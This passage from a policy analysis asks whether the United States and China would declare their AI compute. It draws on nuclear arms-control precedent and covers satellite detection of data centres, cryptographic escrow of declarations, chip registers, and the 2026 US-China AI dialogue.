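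Compliance is hard to judge from outside because the documents are confidential. The best public evidence is who signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one accepted way of meeting the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the documentation chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

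A company can obey the law without signing the code, so the missing Chinese signatures do not prove that Chinese companies are breaking the law. The American signatures are also modest evidence, since they show a promise to hand over figures on request. But OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted that a foreign regulator may see numbers they refuse to publish. They seem more concerned about competitors learning the figures than about disclosure itself.

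### Each country's share of the world's compute

The United States publishes no total and China publishes only a vague one, so estimates of national shares come from private researchers. The best known is in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses a list of about 500 large AI clusters compiled from company announcements, news reports and other public sources. In March 2025, 75 per cent of the computing power on the list was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China.

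The researchers estimated that their list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the shares are accurate only if the clusters they found are typical. Chinese clusters are probably harder to find, given the reasons for hiding them. If the researchers were half as likely to find a Chinese cluster as one elsewhere, correcting for this would double the Chinese entry. China's share would rise to 30 parts in 115, or 26 per cent, and the American share would fall to 65 per cent.

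Beijing's own figure, however, suggests that China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power. That figure was 788 exaFLOPS in mid-2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in January 2026 that the AI chips sold worldwide had the combined power of over 15 million H100s, and that this total was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would have been around 8 million in mid-2025. The comparison is crude, because Epoch counts chips sold and Beijing counts installed capacity, which may include hardware too old to be of much use.

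China probably had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025 and the United States about 70 to 75 per cent, though a Chinese share of 5 or 25 per cent would not be surprising. These shares may have changed since, because American companies have spent heavily on new data centres and Huawei has been making more chips. Outside estimates of the American warhead stockpile have had a much smaller margin of error.

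These shares also depend on how one assigns rented chips to countries. A data centre in Malaysia may contain American chips, belong to a Singaporean company and train models for a Chinese one. Researchers who count by location assign it to Malaysia, and Beijing's domestic total leaves it out. BIS now treats it as Chinese if the customer's headquarters are in China.

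## Whether hidden AI compute could be found or declared safely

Private researchers now look for AI data centres in satellite images, much as others looked for the Chinese silos. Epoch AI launched a public database of large sites in November 2025 with 13 entries, all American, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later it listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment, more than New York City's peak demand of about 11 gigawatts.

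### What a data centre looks like from above

AI chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings, but counting the fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less.

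Epoch estimates the cooling capacity of each unit from its type and the number and size of its fans. It then multiplies by the number of units and subtracts an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the power of the computers. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site gave almost exactly the same figure. Epoch expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building.

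Power connections and permits provide a check. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how this kind of evidence can be combined at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. The local utility had said one new substation would supply 150 MW. Satellite images showed another substation of about the same size, which suggested a further 150 MW, and the utility's announcement supported that figure.

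Images can also expose a false or premature declaration. In April 2025, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation found that workers had not finished the foundations eighteen days before the announcement, and that the steel was still nearing completion in August. At Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines where the company had been offered permits for 15.

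### Finding a site nobody has announced

These successes mostly involved sites that researchers already knew about. Epoch usually starts from news, company announcements or local records. It found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after the *New York Times* had reported that they were there. A Federation of American Scientists report concludes that satellite images are much better for following a known site than for finding a new one, because a data hall can look like any other large building. Matt Korda, who found the silo field near Hami, contributed to the report. Silos were easier to find because a grid of identical domes in an empty desert had few innocent explanations.

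A government that wanted to hide a data centre could keep it out of the news and keep its permits secret. It could also put the chips in an old factory that already had a large power supply. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch says each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but a government might accept some inefficiency for secrecy.

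Small sites are harder to find than large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Inspectors could check that many sites, but the estimate includes only buildings that somebody has labelled as data centres. According to the study, cooling equipment is the main visual clue, and detection becomes infeasible without such a feature.

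Another way to look for hidden sites is to track electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring power grids and generators, along with using spies, whistleblowers and interviews. According to the paper, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which would be difficult to hide from anyone with access to the grid's records. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a military might power a secret site without using the grid. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, matching the capacity of those 100,000 H100s would take only about 32 MW after three years.

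### How much of China the database covers

Epoch estimates that its database covers 45 per cent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. The range is wide partly because nobody knows the world total. Most of the listed sites are American, so coverage of China is probably lower, even though Epoch includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

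Three Chinese campuses in the database show what outsiders can see. At Horinger in Inner Mongolia, workers began clearing land for a Huawei data centre in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the opening of the first building to June 2025. By then the exterior was finished, and a satellite image showed coloured smears on the cooling fans. This suggests the fans were running, because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in several places. In September 2026 the local government announced that another building had passed a completion step. Chinese secrecy about AI sites is therefore far from total, and local officials sometimes publish information that researchers would otherwise have to find themselves.

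The table compares the three with Colossus 2, xAI's newer site and the largest in the database by computing capacity. It gives capacity as the number of H100s that would match each site's peak speed. The figures for the Chinese sites, Zhangbei and Ulanqab, come from Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

| Site | Power for computing equipment | Chips, as Epoch infers them | Capacity in H100s | H100s per MW |
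|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 170 MW | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 480 |
| Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 190 |
| Ulanqab | 221 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 560 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | mostly Nvidia | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |

The three Chinese sites add up to the equivalent of 236,000 H100s, but most of their buildings opened after June 2025, when Beijing's own total implied about 800,000 nationwide. At the end of that month Horinger had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s and Ulanqab had none. Even if Zhangbei already had all its present chips, the three sites would have held only about 6 per cent of the national total. Epoch has studied at least one other Chinese campus, at Wuhu, so that figure understates the share it knows about, and Beijing may also have overstated the total. Still, most of China's AI compute in 2025 was probably elsewhere, much of it in smaller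 data centres.

### From megawatts to operations

Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same power supply, but Epoch estimates that Horinger has two and a half times the computing capacity. The difference depends on Epoch's inference about which chips are inside. When Epoch has no direct information, it guesses the chip from the building's opening date and what the owner is thought to have bought. If Zhangbei contained the same chips as Ulanqab, it would have the capacity of about 94,000 H100s instead of the estimated 32,000. This method is weakest for smuggled chips, because the owner's known purchases would not include them.

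The size of a possible training run is more uncertain still. Suppose analysts know that a site supplies 100 MW to its computers, and they assume that it uses chips like the H100, at 1.4 kilowatts each. The site then has about 70,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and the developer uses 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, the run takes

70,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 operations.

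That is about twice the threshold of 10^26 in the California and New York laws. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| The 100 MW must also run the cooling | about 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Chips that do half as much work per watt | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Chips like those at Zhangbei | 0.6 × 10^26 |
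| Half of the chips serve customers | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| All of the chips serve customers | none |

In the row on cooling, the power per chip rises to about 1.9 kilowatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about 1.3 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of the server. Adding Epoch's usual allowances for other computing equipment and for cooling brings this to between 1.8 and 2.1 kilowatts.

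Power is therefore better evidence of what a site could do than of what it did. If analysts have the chips roughly right, they can rule out that a 100 MW site performed 10^27 operations in three months, but they can't tell whether it trained a model at all. Developers also use AI chips for inference, running a finished model to answer customers' requests, and the building looks the same from outside. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference. An analyst who knew only the number of chips might easily mistake this for a huge training cluster. DeepSeek could also decide later to use the chips for training without altering the building.

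Satellites may eventually show more about activity inside data centres. SatVu, a British company, launched a thermal-imaging satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of 3.5 metres, enough to show which halls are hot. Training and inference both produce heat, but electricity records might help to distinguish them, since customers' demand for inference rises and falls during the day. An outsider would need the utility's cooperation or a spy to get those records.

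Satellites also cannot show whether several sites are part of one training run. Epoch counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as a single data centre, but says they "may or may not be networked together". Under the example's assumptions, a 20 MW site would need about 200 days to reach 10^26 operations. Five such sites could together do it in 40 days if the links between them were fast enough to avoid delays. An outsider who found one of them might reasonably dismiss it as too small to matter.

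### Sealing a declaration

A government might be more willing to declare what satellites cannot see if it did not have to reveal it at once. Cryptographers have a method for this, called a commitment, which is like handing over a locked box and keeping the key. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) adapted it for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korean nuclear sites at the start of any agreement, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to target those sites if the talks failed.

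Under the proposal, North Korea would write an entry for each site, giving its location and the number of weapons there. It would add a long random number to the entry and put both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash to the text, or find a different text with the same hash. North Korea would give American officials only the hashes. To open an entry later, it would reveal the text and the random number, and the officials would hash them again and check that the result matched the hash they already held.

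Without the random number, the Americans could guess the entry. If the entry gave only a warhead count between 0 and 1,000 for a known base, a computer could hash all 1,001 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. A secret 256-bit random number has about 10^77 possible values, which makes guessing infeasible. The inspecting side supplies a second random number, which proves that the other side made the commitment after receiving it rather than years earlier.

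A list of hashes could still reveal the number of sites. To prevent this, Philippe and colleagues covered the map of North Korea with 151,200 points about a mile apart and gave every point an entry, even if it was empty. The government would combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represented the whole country. To open one entry, it would release that entry and 18 intermediate hashes, which reveal nothing about any other location. It could also seal the inventory separately inside the entry, so inspectors would learn where a site was before learning what it contained.

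The mathematics shows only that the declaration hasn't changed. A government can write "nothing here" for a secret weapons store, and the hash will still match. Somebody has to suspect the right location before the lie can be caught. If American intelligence did, it could ask North Korea to open the entry for that location. If the entry declared the site, that would settle the matter until an inspection. Otherwise a special inspection would follow, and Philippe and colleagues hope that this risk would encourage an honest declaration from the start.

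The two governments could use the same scheme for AI compute, with an entry for each data centre listing its chips, power supply and operator. Satellites can already see large sites, so their locations would need little protection, and the other details could stay sealed for years. Chip counts lose some of their military and commercial value as the chips age, but evidence of smuggling can stay damaging. A Chinese company that truthfully recorded banned Nvidia chips in 2026 could still expose its supplier by opening the entry in 2030, so it would have a motive to leave them out.

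A sealed declaration also does little to reassure a rival while it stays sealed. If Beijing gave Washington a hash tomorrow, American officials would know no more about Chinese compute or warheads than they do today. But Glaser and Philippe (2017) argued in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* that old sealed records would later let a state show inspectors the history of a particular warhead. A government can therefore start keeping such records before it has agreed to any treaty.

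Some newer schemes would offer reassurance sooner. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. In principle, a state could prove that its sealed entries added up to fewer than 1,000 warheads without opening any of them, although the proof would not cover warheads left out of the entries. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, proposes that a state limit its deployed ICBMs and periodically open some of its silos to show that they are empty. Satellites would check silos selected using public random numbers, so the state would not need a treaty partner. This would be difficult to copy for compute because satellites cannot see inside servers.

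### Registers, inspections and training records

Proposals for verifying AI agreements try to follow the chips from the factory to the training run. A chip register would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, rather as New START gave every missile an identifier. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a register of new ones could start at the factories. For chips already sold, the owner is easier to trace than the building. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company, but that the facilities in its database housed only 15 per cent of them. (Epoch's newer figure of 45 per cent measures computing capacity and includes many more sites.)

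The 4.5 million chips with no known owner would be enough for 45 clusters of 100,000 chips each. Governments could probably trace many of them with customs and sales records that private researchers cannot see. Smuggled chips would remain a problem, and the United States would have to rely on China for records of the chips that Huawei makes.

Inspectors would then compare the register with the data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several overlapping checks. Inspectors could visit declared sites and look for hidden rooms, cameras could record anyone removing chips, and suppliers of specialised parts could disclose their customers. Many data centres already have security cameras, so camera monitoring would be less intrusive than it sounds. Inspectors could also question implausible explanations, such as an AI company's claim to have spent a billion dollars'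 worth of compute on weather simulations.

According to the same study, its methods for finding undeclared clusters would work poorly against underwater data centres and other hidden sites whose owners are careful about security. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, which weakens any system that looks for big ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that some methods of detecting underground construction cannot by themselves distinguish a data centre from other underground structures.

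Training records would cover what the chips had done. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory. The developer would keep records showing how each training run had produced the model in the snapshot, and an inspector could repeat a short part of the run to check that the results matched. This would support a FLOP declaration much more firmly than a satellite image could. Shavit's plan also requires governments to monitor chip sales, because inspectors need to know where the chips are. Otherwise, a developer could keep perfect records for some chips while using a large number of untracked ones.

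### What inspectors might learn by accident

Checking compute this closely would require inspectors to enter buildings that also do ordinary business. Governments have found this difficult with other technologies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies 24 military technologies that also have civilian uses and tries to explain why states manage to limit some but not others. It focuses on distinguishability, meaning how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use, and integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

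Low distinguishability makes closer inspection necessary. A rival can count battleships from a distance because they don't look like cargo ships, but a military drone may look just like a civilian one. High integration makes inspection more dangerous, because inspectors may see secrets unrelated to the agreement. A visit to a busy shipyard to check one class of warship could reveal much about the rest of the navy. Coe and Vaynman described this trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing oneself to attack, and now commercial secrets are at risk as well.

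States can often cope with one of these problems. Nuclear technology has similar civilian and military forms, but its uses are narrow, so many governments have accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear plants. Warships and military aircraft have many uses but are fairly easy to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe find that almost no agreements have emerged in a "dead zone" of technologies that are widely used and whose civilian and military forms are hard to tell apart, such as drones, cyber weapons and space weapons. They acknowledge that politics also affects whether states cooperate.

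AI compute seems to belong in or near the dead zone. The same chips can switch from answering customers' questions to analysing military intelligence within hours, and outsiders would not see the change. An inspector might also learn who rents the data centre, how its operator connects the chips and where its security is weak. A thorough training record could reveal methods that a developer has spent billions of dollars on. American companies would worry about Chinese inspectors learning this, and Chinese companies would worry about American inspectors finding chips they were not allowed to buy.

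The comparison is less discouraging for a simple declaration of capacity than for a ban on military AI. A declaration could count every advanced chip without separating military from civilian ones, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. The large clusters that matter most are also in far fewer places than computers in general. Inspectors could perhaps count covered servers without seeing what was running on them, as New START inspectors counted covered warheads. They could then confirm a chip total, but they would have to see much more to confirm a list of training runs.

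## What the nuclear record predicts about AI declarations

The simplest way to apply the nuclear record to AI is by analogy:

1. Washington discloses its warheads and Beijing does not.
2. They differ because of lasting national dispositions, one open and one secretive.
3. AI compute resembles warheads in the respects that matter for disclosure.
4. So Washington would declare its compute and Beijing would not.

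The argument in this form is a reconstruction, because some prominent comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons address other questions. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) asked whether inspectors could check an AI agreement. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those arms controllers have already overcome. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) applied deterrence to AI, arguing that states will hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025) rejected the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology. None of these arguments settles whether a government that publishes its warhead total would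 also publish its chip total.

### Testing the premises

Washington is more open about its nuclear stockpile than Beijing, but it has repeatedly stopped publishing totals. Of the nine year-end totals from 2017 to 2025, the American government released only three within about a year. The newest published total is now more than three years old.

The claim about dispositions is weaker. The first Trump administration released one year's stockpile total in March 2018 and refused to release the next in April 2019. A policy that can change that much in thirteen months under one president is a poor basis for predicting what a later president would do with a different technology. China has been far more consistent, since no Chinese leader has ever published a warhead number. But the same government declares its chemical plants and lets foreign inspectors into them. If Beijing has a lasting disposition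 toward secrecy, it seems to be about the size of its nuclear force.

Compute declarations also go out of date faster than warhead declarations. Between 2017 and 2023 the American stockpile never changed by more than 55 warheads in a year, or about 1.5 per cent. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and a country whose compute grew at that rate would have more than three times as much as it had declared a year earlier. An old compute total is therefore safer to release than an old warhead total, but also less reassuring.

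The two kinds of information also expose a country to different dangers. A rival might use a warhead total, but not a chip total, to judge whether it could destroy the country's whole nuclear force in a first strike. A list of data centres could help a saboteur, and if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that states will threaten each other's AI projects, it would be a list of targets, much like a list of silos. Washington could also use a Chinese chip inventory to trace and cut off China's suppliers, a risk with no nuclear counterpart.

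The conclusion is already wrong about national totals, since Beijing publishes one for AI computing capacity and Washington doesn't.

### Three explanations of the gap

What the nuclear record predicts for AI depends on why China and the United States differ over disclosing their warheads. One explanation is that Beijing is generally secretive and Washington generally open. This accounts well for China's refusal to disclose even its warhead totals from decades ago. If it is right, we should expect China to hide its chips, sites and training runs alike, and the United States to declare its own.

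Another explanation is that the weaker side fears exposure. China has far less AI compute than the United States, so it is the weaker side here too. We would therefore expect it to hide whatever would help Washington slow it down, though it could release figures that are hard to exploit or make it look strong. The United States could safely declare its total compute, but disclosing figures about its training runs would be riskier because rivals can learn from them.

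The gap may also exist because China has never had a reciprocal obligation to disclose. Washington gave Moscow the coordinates of its silos under New START because Moscow did the same. If so, neither the United States nor China would declare much about its AI compute to the other now, but both would under a binding exchange. This explains the gap in detailed data but not the gap in stockpile totals, which Washington published without getting anything in return.

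The table gives the predictions for the present, with no AI treaty in force, next to what the two countries do.

| | If habit explains the gap | If fear of exposure does | If the lack of a reciprocal duty does | Practice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total chips, United States | declares | declares | withholds | no official total |
| Total chips, China | withholds | withholds, or gives a vague figure | withholds | publishes operations per second, not chip numbers |
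| Site locations, United States | declares | declares most | withholds | permits and company announcements reveal many |
| Site locations, China | withholds | withholds all but the obvious ones | withholds | local governments announce some |
| Training runs, United States | declares | withholds what rivals could copy | withholds | no federal reporting duty; leading companies mostly silent |
| Training runs, China | withholds | may give operations, but not chips | withholds | regulators collect some data; developers of open models publish figures |

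Habit is the worst predictor, since it is wrong about national totals and training runs in both countries. Fear of exposure predicts China's behavior well, but only part of that success counts in its favor, because a prediction that China will "withhold, or give a vague figure" is hard to get wrong and is easier to write once the figure is known. The lack of a reciprocal duty fits the American government's silence but not Beijing's published total.

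A different explanation may fit each country best. Fear of exposure seems to shape what Chinese companies say about their hardware. The American government is silent mainly because companies don't currently have to give it the numbers, a situation with no parallel in the nuclear record.

### Chips, sites and training runs

A Chinese total given in chips would reveal much more than the current total in operations per second, which combines old and new hardware of every make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials can account for 700,000 advanced chips in China from export licences, customs records and estimates of Huawei's production. If Beijing truthfully declared 900,000, the other 200,000 would have to be smuggled chips or Huawei chips that Washington had missed. Either answer would help the officials who write export controls. The same subtraction could make a warhead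 total dangerous to a small nuclear force, but it is more practical with chips because officials can act on a rough answer without risking a war. Beijing is therefore likely to keep publishing operations per second and to resist a count by type of chip.

Beijing would learn less from an American compute total, because private researchers already estimate how many chips the big American companies have bought. The stockpile precedent suggests that some presidents would publish such a total and others would not.

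China's secrecy about its silo fields is a misleading guide to whether it would disclose the locations of commercial data centres, which are just as visible. Beijing has never acknowledged the silos, although anyone can buy pictures of them, but local officials in Inner Mongolia held a public ceremony for a Huawei data centre before the builders had cleared the land. A commercial data centre brings jobs and investment, and officials want the credit. Both countries would probably lose little by listing their large commercial sites. The nuclear record is a better guide to military clusters, because the armed forces would own the chips and decide what to say about them. The United States gave Russia the positions of its silos only under a treaty, and China has not disclosed its own to anyone.

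Training runs are the hardest of the three for either government to declare. The closest nuclear comparison is notice of a missile launch, which Beijing gives to several countries, mostly so that ships and aircraft can keep clear. Nobody has to keep clear of a training run, so governments lack that reason to give notice. For about a year, Washington required developers to report planned runs, but only to the US government, and it then cancelled the requirement. After a run, disclosure depends mostly on whether the developer publishes the model's weights, which the nuclear record does not help predict.

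### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much depends on the explanation for China's secrecy. All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about China's warheads thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing would accept AI declarations. The observer then learns that Beijing hides its warhead total.

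How far the estimate should fall depends on how likely Beijing would be to hide its warheads in each case. Suppose a China willing to declare compute would still hide them with probability 0.8, and an unwilling China would hide them with probability 0.95. The chance that Beijing is willing becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.905, or about 27 per cent.

The news about warheads has hardly mattered, because both versions of China would probably hide them. Now suppose a willing China would hide its warheads with a probability of only 0.3:

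(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.09 / 0.755, or about 12 per cent.

The higher figure, 0.8, suits someone who thinks Beijing hides its warheads for reasons specific to nuclear war, or because no treaty has ever given it something in return. Someone who attributes the secrecy to a general habit that would probably extend to chips should use the lower figure, 0.3. If the two views seem equally plausible, the midpoint of 0.55 gives about 20 per cent.

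China's record on chemical plants is a reason to prefer the higher figure. Beijing has accepted hundreds of inspections of its chemical industry while hiding its warheads, so a state can be open in one field and secretive in another. If 0.8 is about right, the final answer depends almost entirely on the observer's starting estimate of 30 per cent, which has to be based on evidence about AI.

Ten years of Chinese silence are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one year, because the Chinese government is more likely to have settled on a policy long ago and kept to it than to have reconsidered the question each year. Applying the milder calculation once for each of the ten years would lower the chance from 30 per cent to about 7, but that would wrongly treat each year's silence as new evidence.

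The American record is no more informative. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington would declare its AI compute. Suppose also that the probability of it having published a nuclear stockpile total at some point is 0.9 if it would declare its compute and 0.7 if it would not. Learning that it did publish a total raises the chance of a compute declaration from 50 to 56 per cent, and the years in which it refused to publish one should then lower that chance again.

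### Companies own most of the chips

Barack Obama's administration disclosed the size of the American warhead stockpile in 2010, but a president who wanted to be as open about AI compute would have no official number to release, because companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta own most of the AI chips in the United States. Most of the American nuclear record is about whether officials will release a number they already have, so it is a poor model for a declaration that would require the government to collect the number first.

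This objection is right about declassification, but private ownership would not necessarily stop Washington from declaring compute. Chemical plants are a better comparison, since private companies own most of those too. American companies file their declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which now also controls chip exports. Private ownership delayed the American declarations by about three years but did not prevent them. The treaty came into force in April 1997, Congress passed the law requiring companies to report in October 1998, and companies filed their first declarations in 2000. Collection can also be much faster. The Commerce Department sent out its compute survey within three months of President Biden's 2023 order.

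The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. American producers would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out, and their trade association supported joining. No AI agreement offers companies a similar reward. The closest equivalent is access to the European market, for which several American developers have agreed to show their compute figures to a regulator on request. They might well object to Washington passing the same figures to Beijing.

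Private companies in China that use smuggled chips might leave them out of their reports to the government, even though Beijing can put more pressure on its companies than Washington can on American ones. Beijing could then give Washington a false total without knowing it. That could hardly happen with warheads, because the Chinese armed forces hold them.

The chemical comparison also weakens the original argument, because both countries declare their chemical plants under the same treaty and admit the same inspectors. If compute is more like chemicals than like warheads, the two countries' difference in openness largely disappears once both have a binding duty to declare it. However, both governments seem to think their position in the world depends on AI, and neither thinks that about its chemical plants.

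### The dialogue of 2026

The two governments began a new series of talks on AI in September 2026, which allows a first test of these predictions. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the opening session took place during trade consultations in the United States. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. (American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks.)

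Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended on 25 September with both governments agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

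Neither text defined an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. This is the ownership problem again, because a government cannot pass on warnings it has not received from companies. California requires large developers to report critical incidents, but to the state, not to the federal officials who would use the channel.

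ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese agenda seems to have been more specific. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations as saying that the two sides would discuss how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one of them failed to report.

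Trump and Xi added little in writing when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) claimed that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The Chinese account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, was vaguer and pledged greater cooperation on AI. Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The understanding is a statement of intentions, the kind of transparency Beijing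 has long preferred in nuclear matters, and this time Washington seems content with it too.

The two governments have exchanged views and promises, but none of these reports describes either one giving the other a chip total, a list of data centres or details of a training run, or sending a warning through the incident channel. A channel can also go unused when it is most needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

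Neither side's known agenda mentions compute data, but this is weak evidence that either would refuse to share it, because nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone asked. Officials' statements on related subjects are not encouraging. At Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent argued after the summit that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA.

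The dialogue is slight evidence against a general habit of secrecy, since Beijing agreed to a channel for reporting its own accidents and reportedly wanted to discuss deadlines for using it. But it is little help in deciding whether China's secrecy comes from fear of exposure or from the lack of a reciprocal duty. A government that fears exposure could still agree to report a runaway AI agent, because the report need not reveal how many chips the country has. The promise is also mutual, so the agreement fits the reciprocal explanation too.

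Later events could show which explanation is better. If Beijing accepts a fixed deadline for reporting AI incidents to Washington, it will have gone further than any promise it has made to the United States about missile launches, and predictions based on the nuclear record will have been too pessimistic. If it stops publishing its national computing total once that figure becomes useful to American planners, it will be repeating what it did with its civilian plutonium, and fear of exposure will look like the better explanation. An American offer to exchange chip totals would be the most direct test, because Washington never offered China the exchange it had with Russia.

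UDN reported that the next session was due on 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Press reports do not yet make clear whether the session took place as planned. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.
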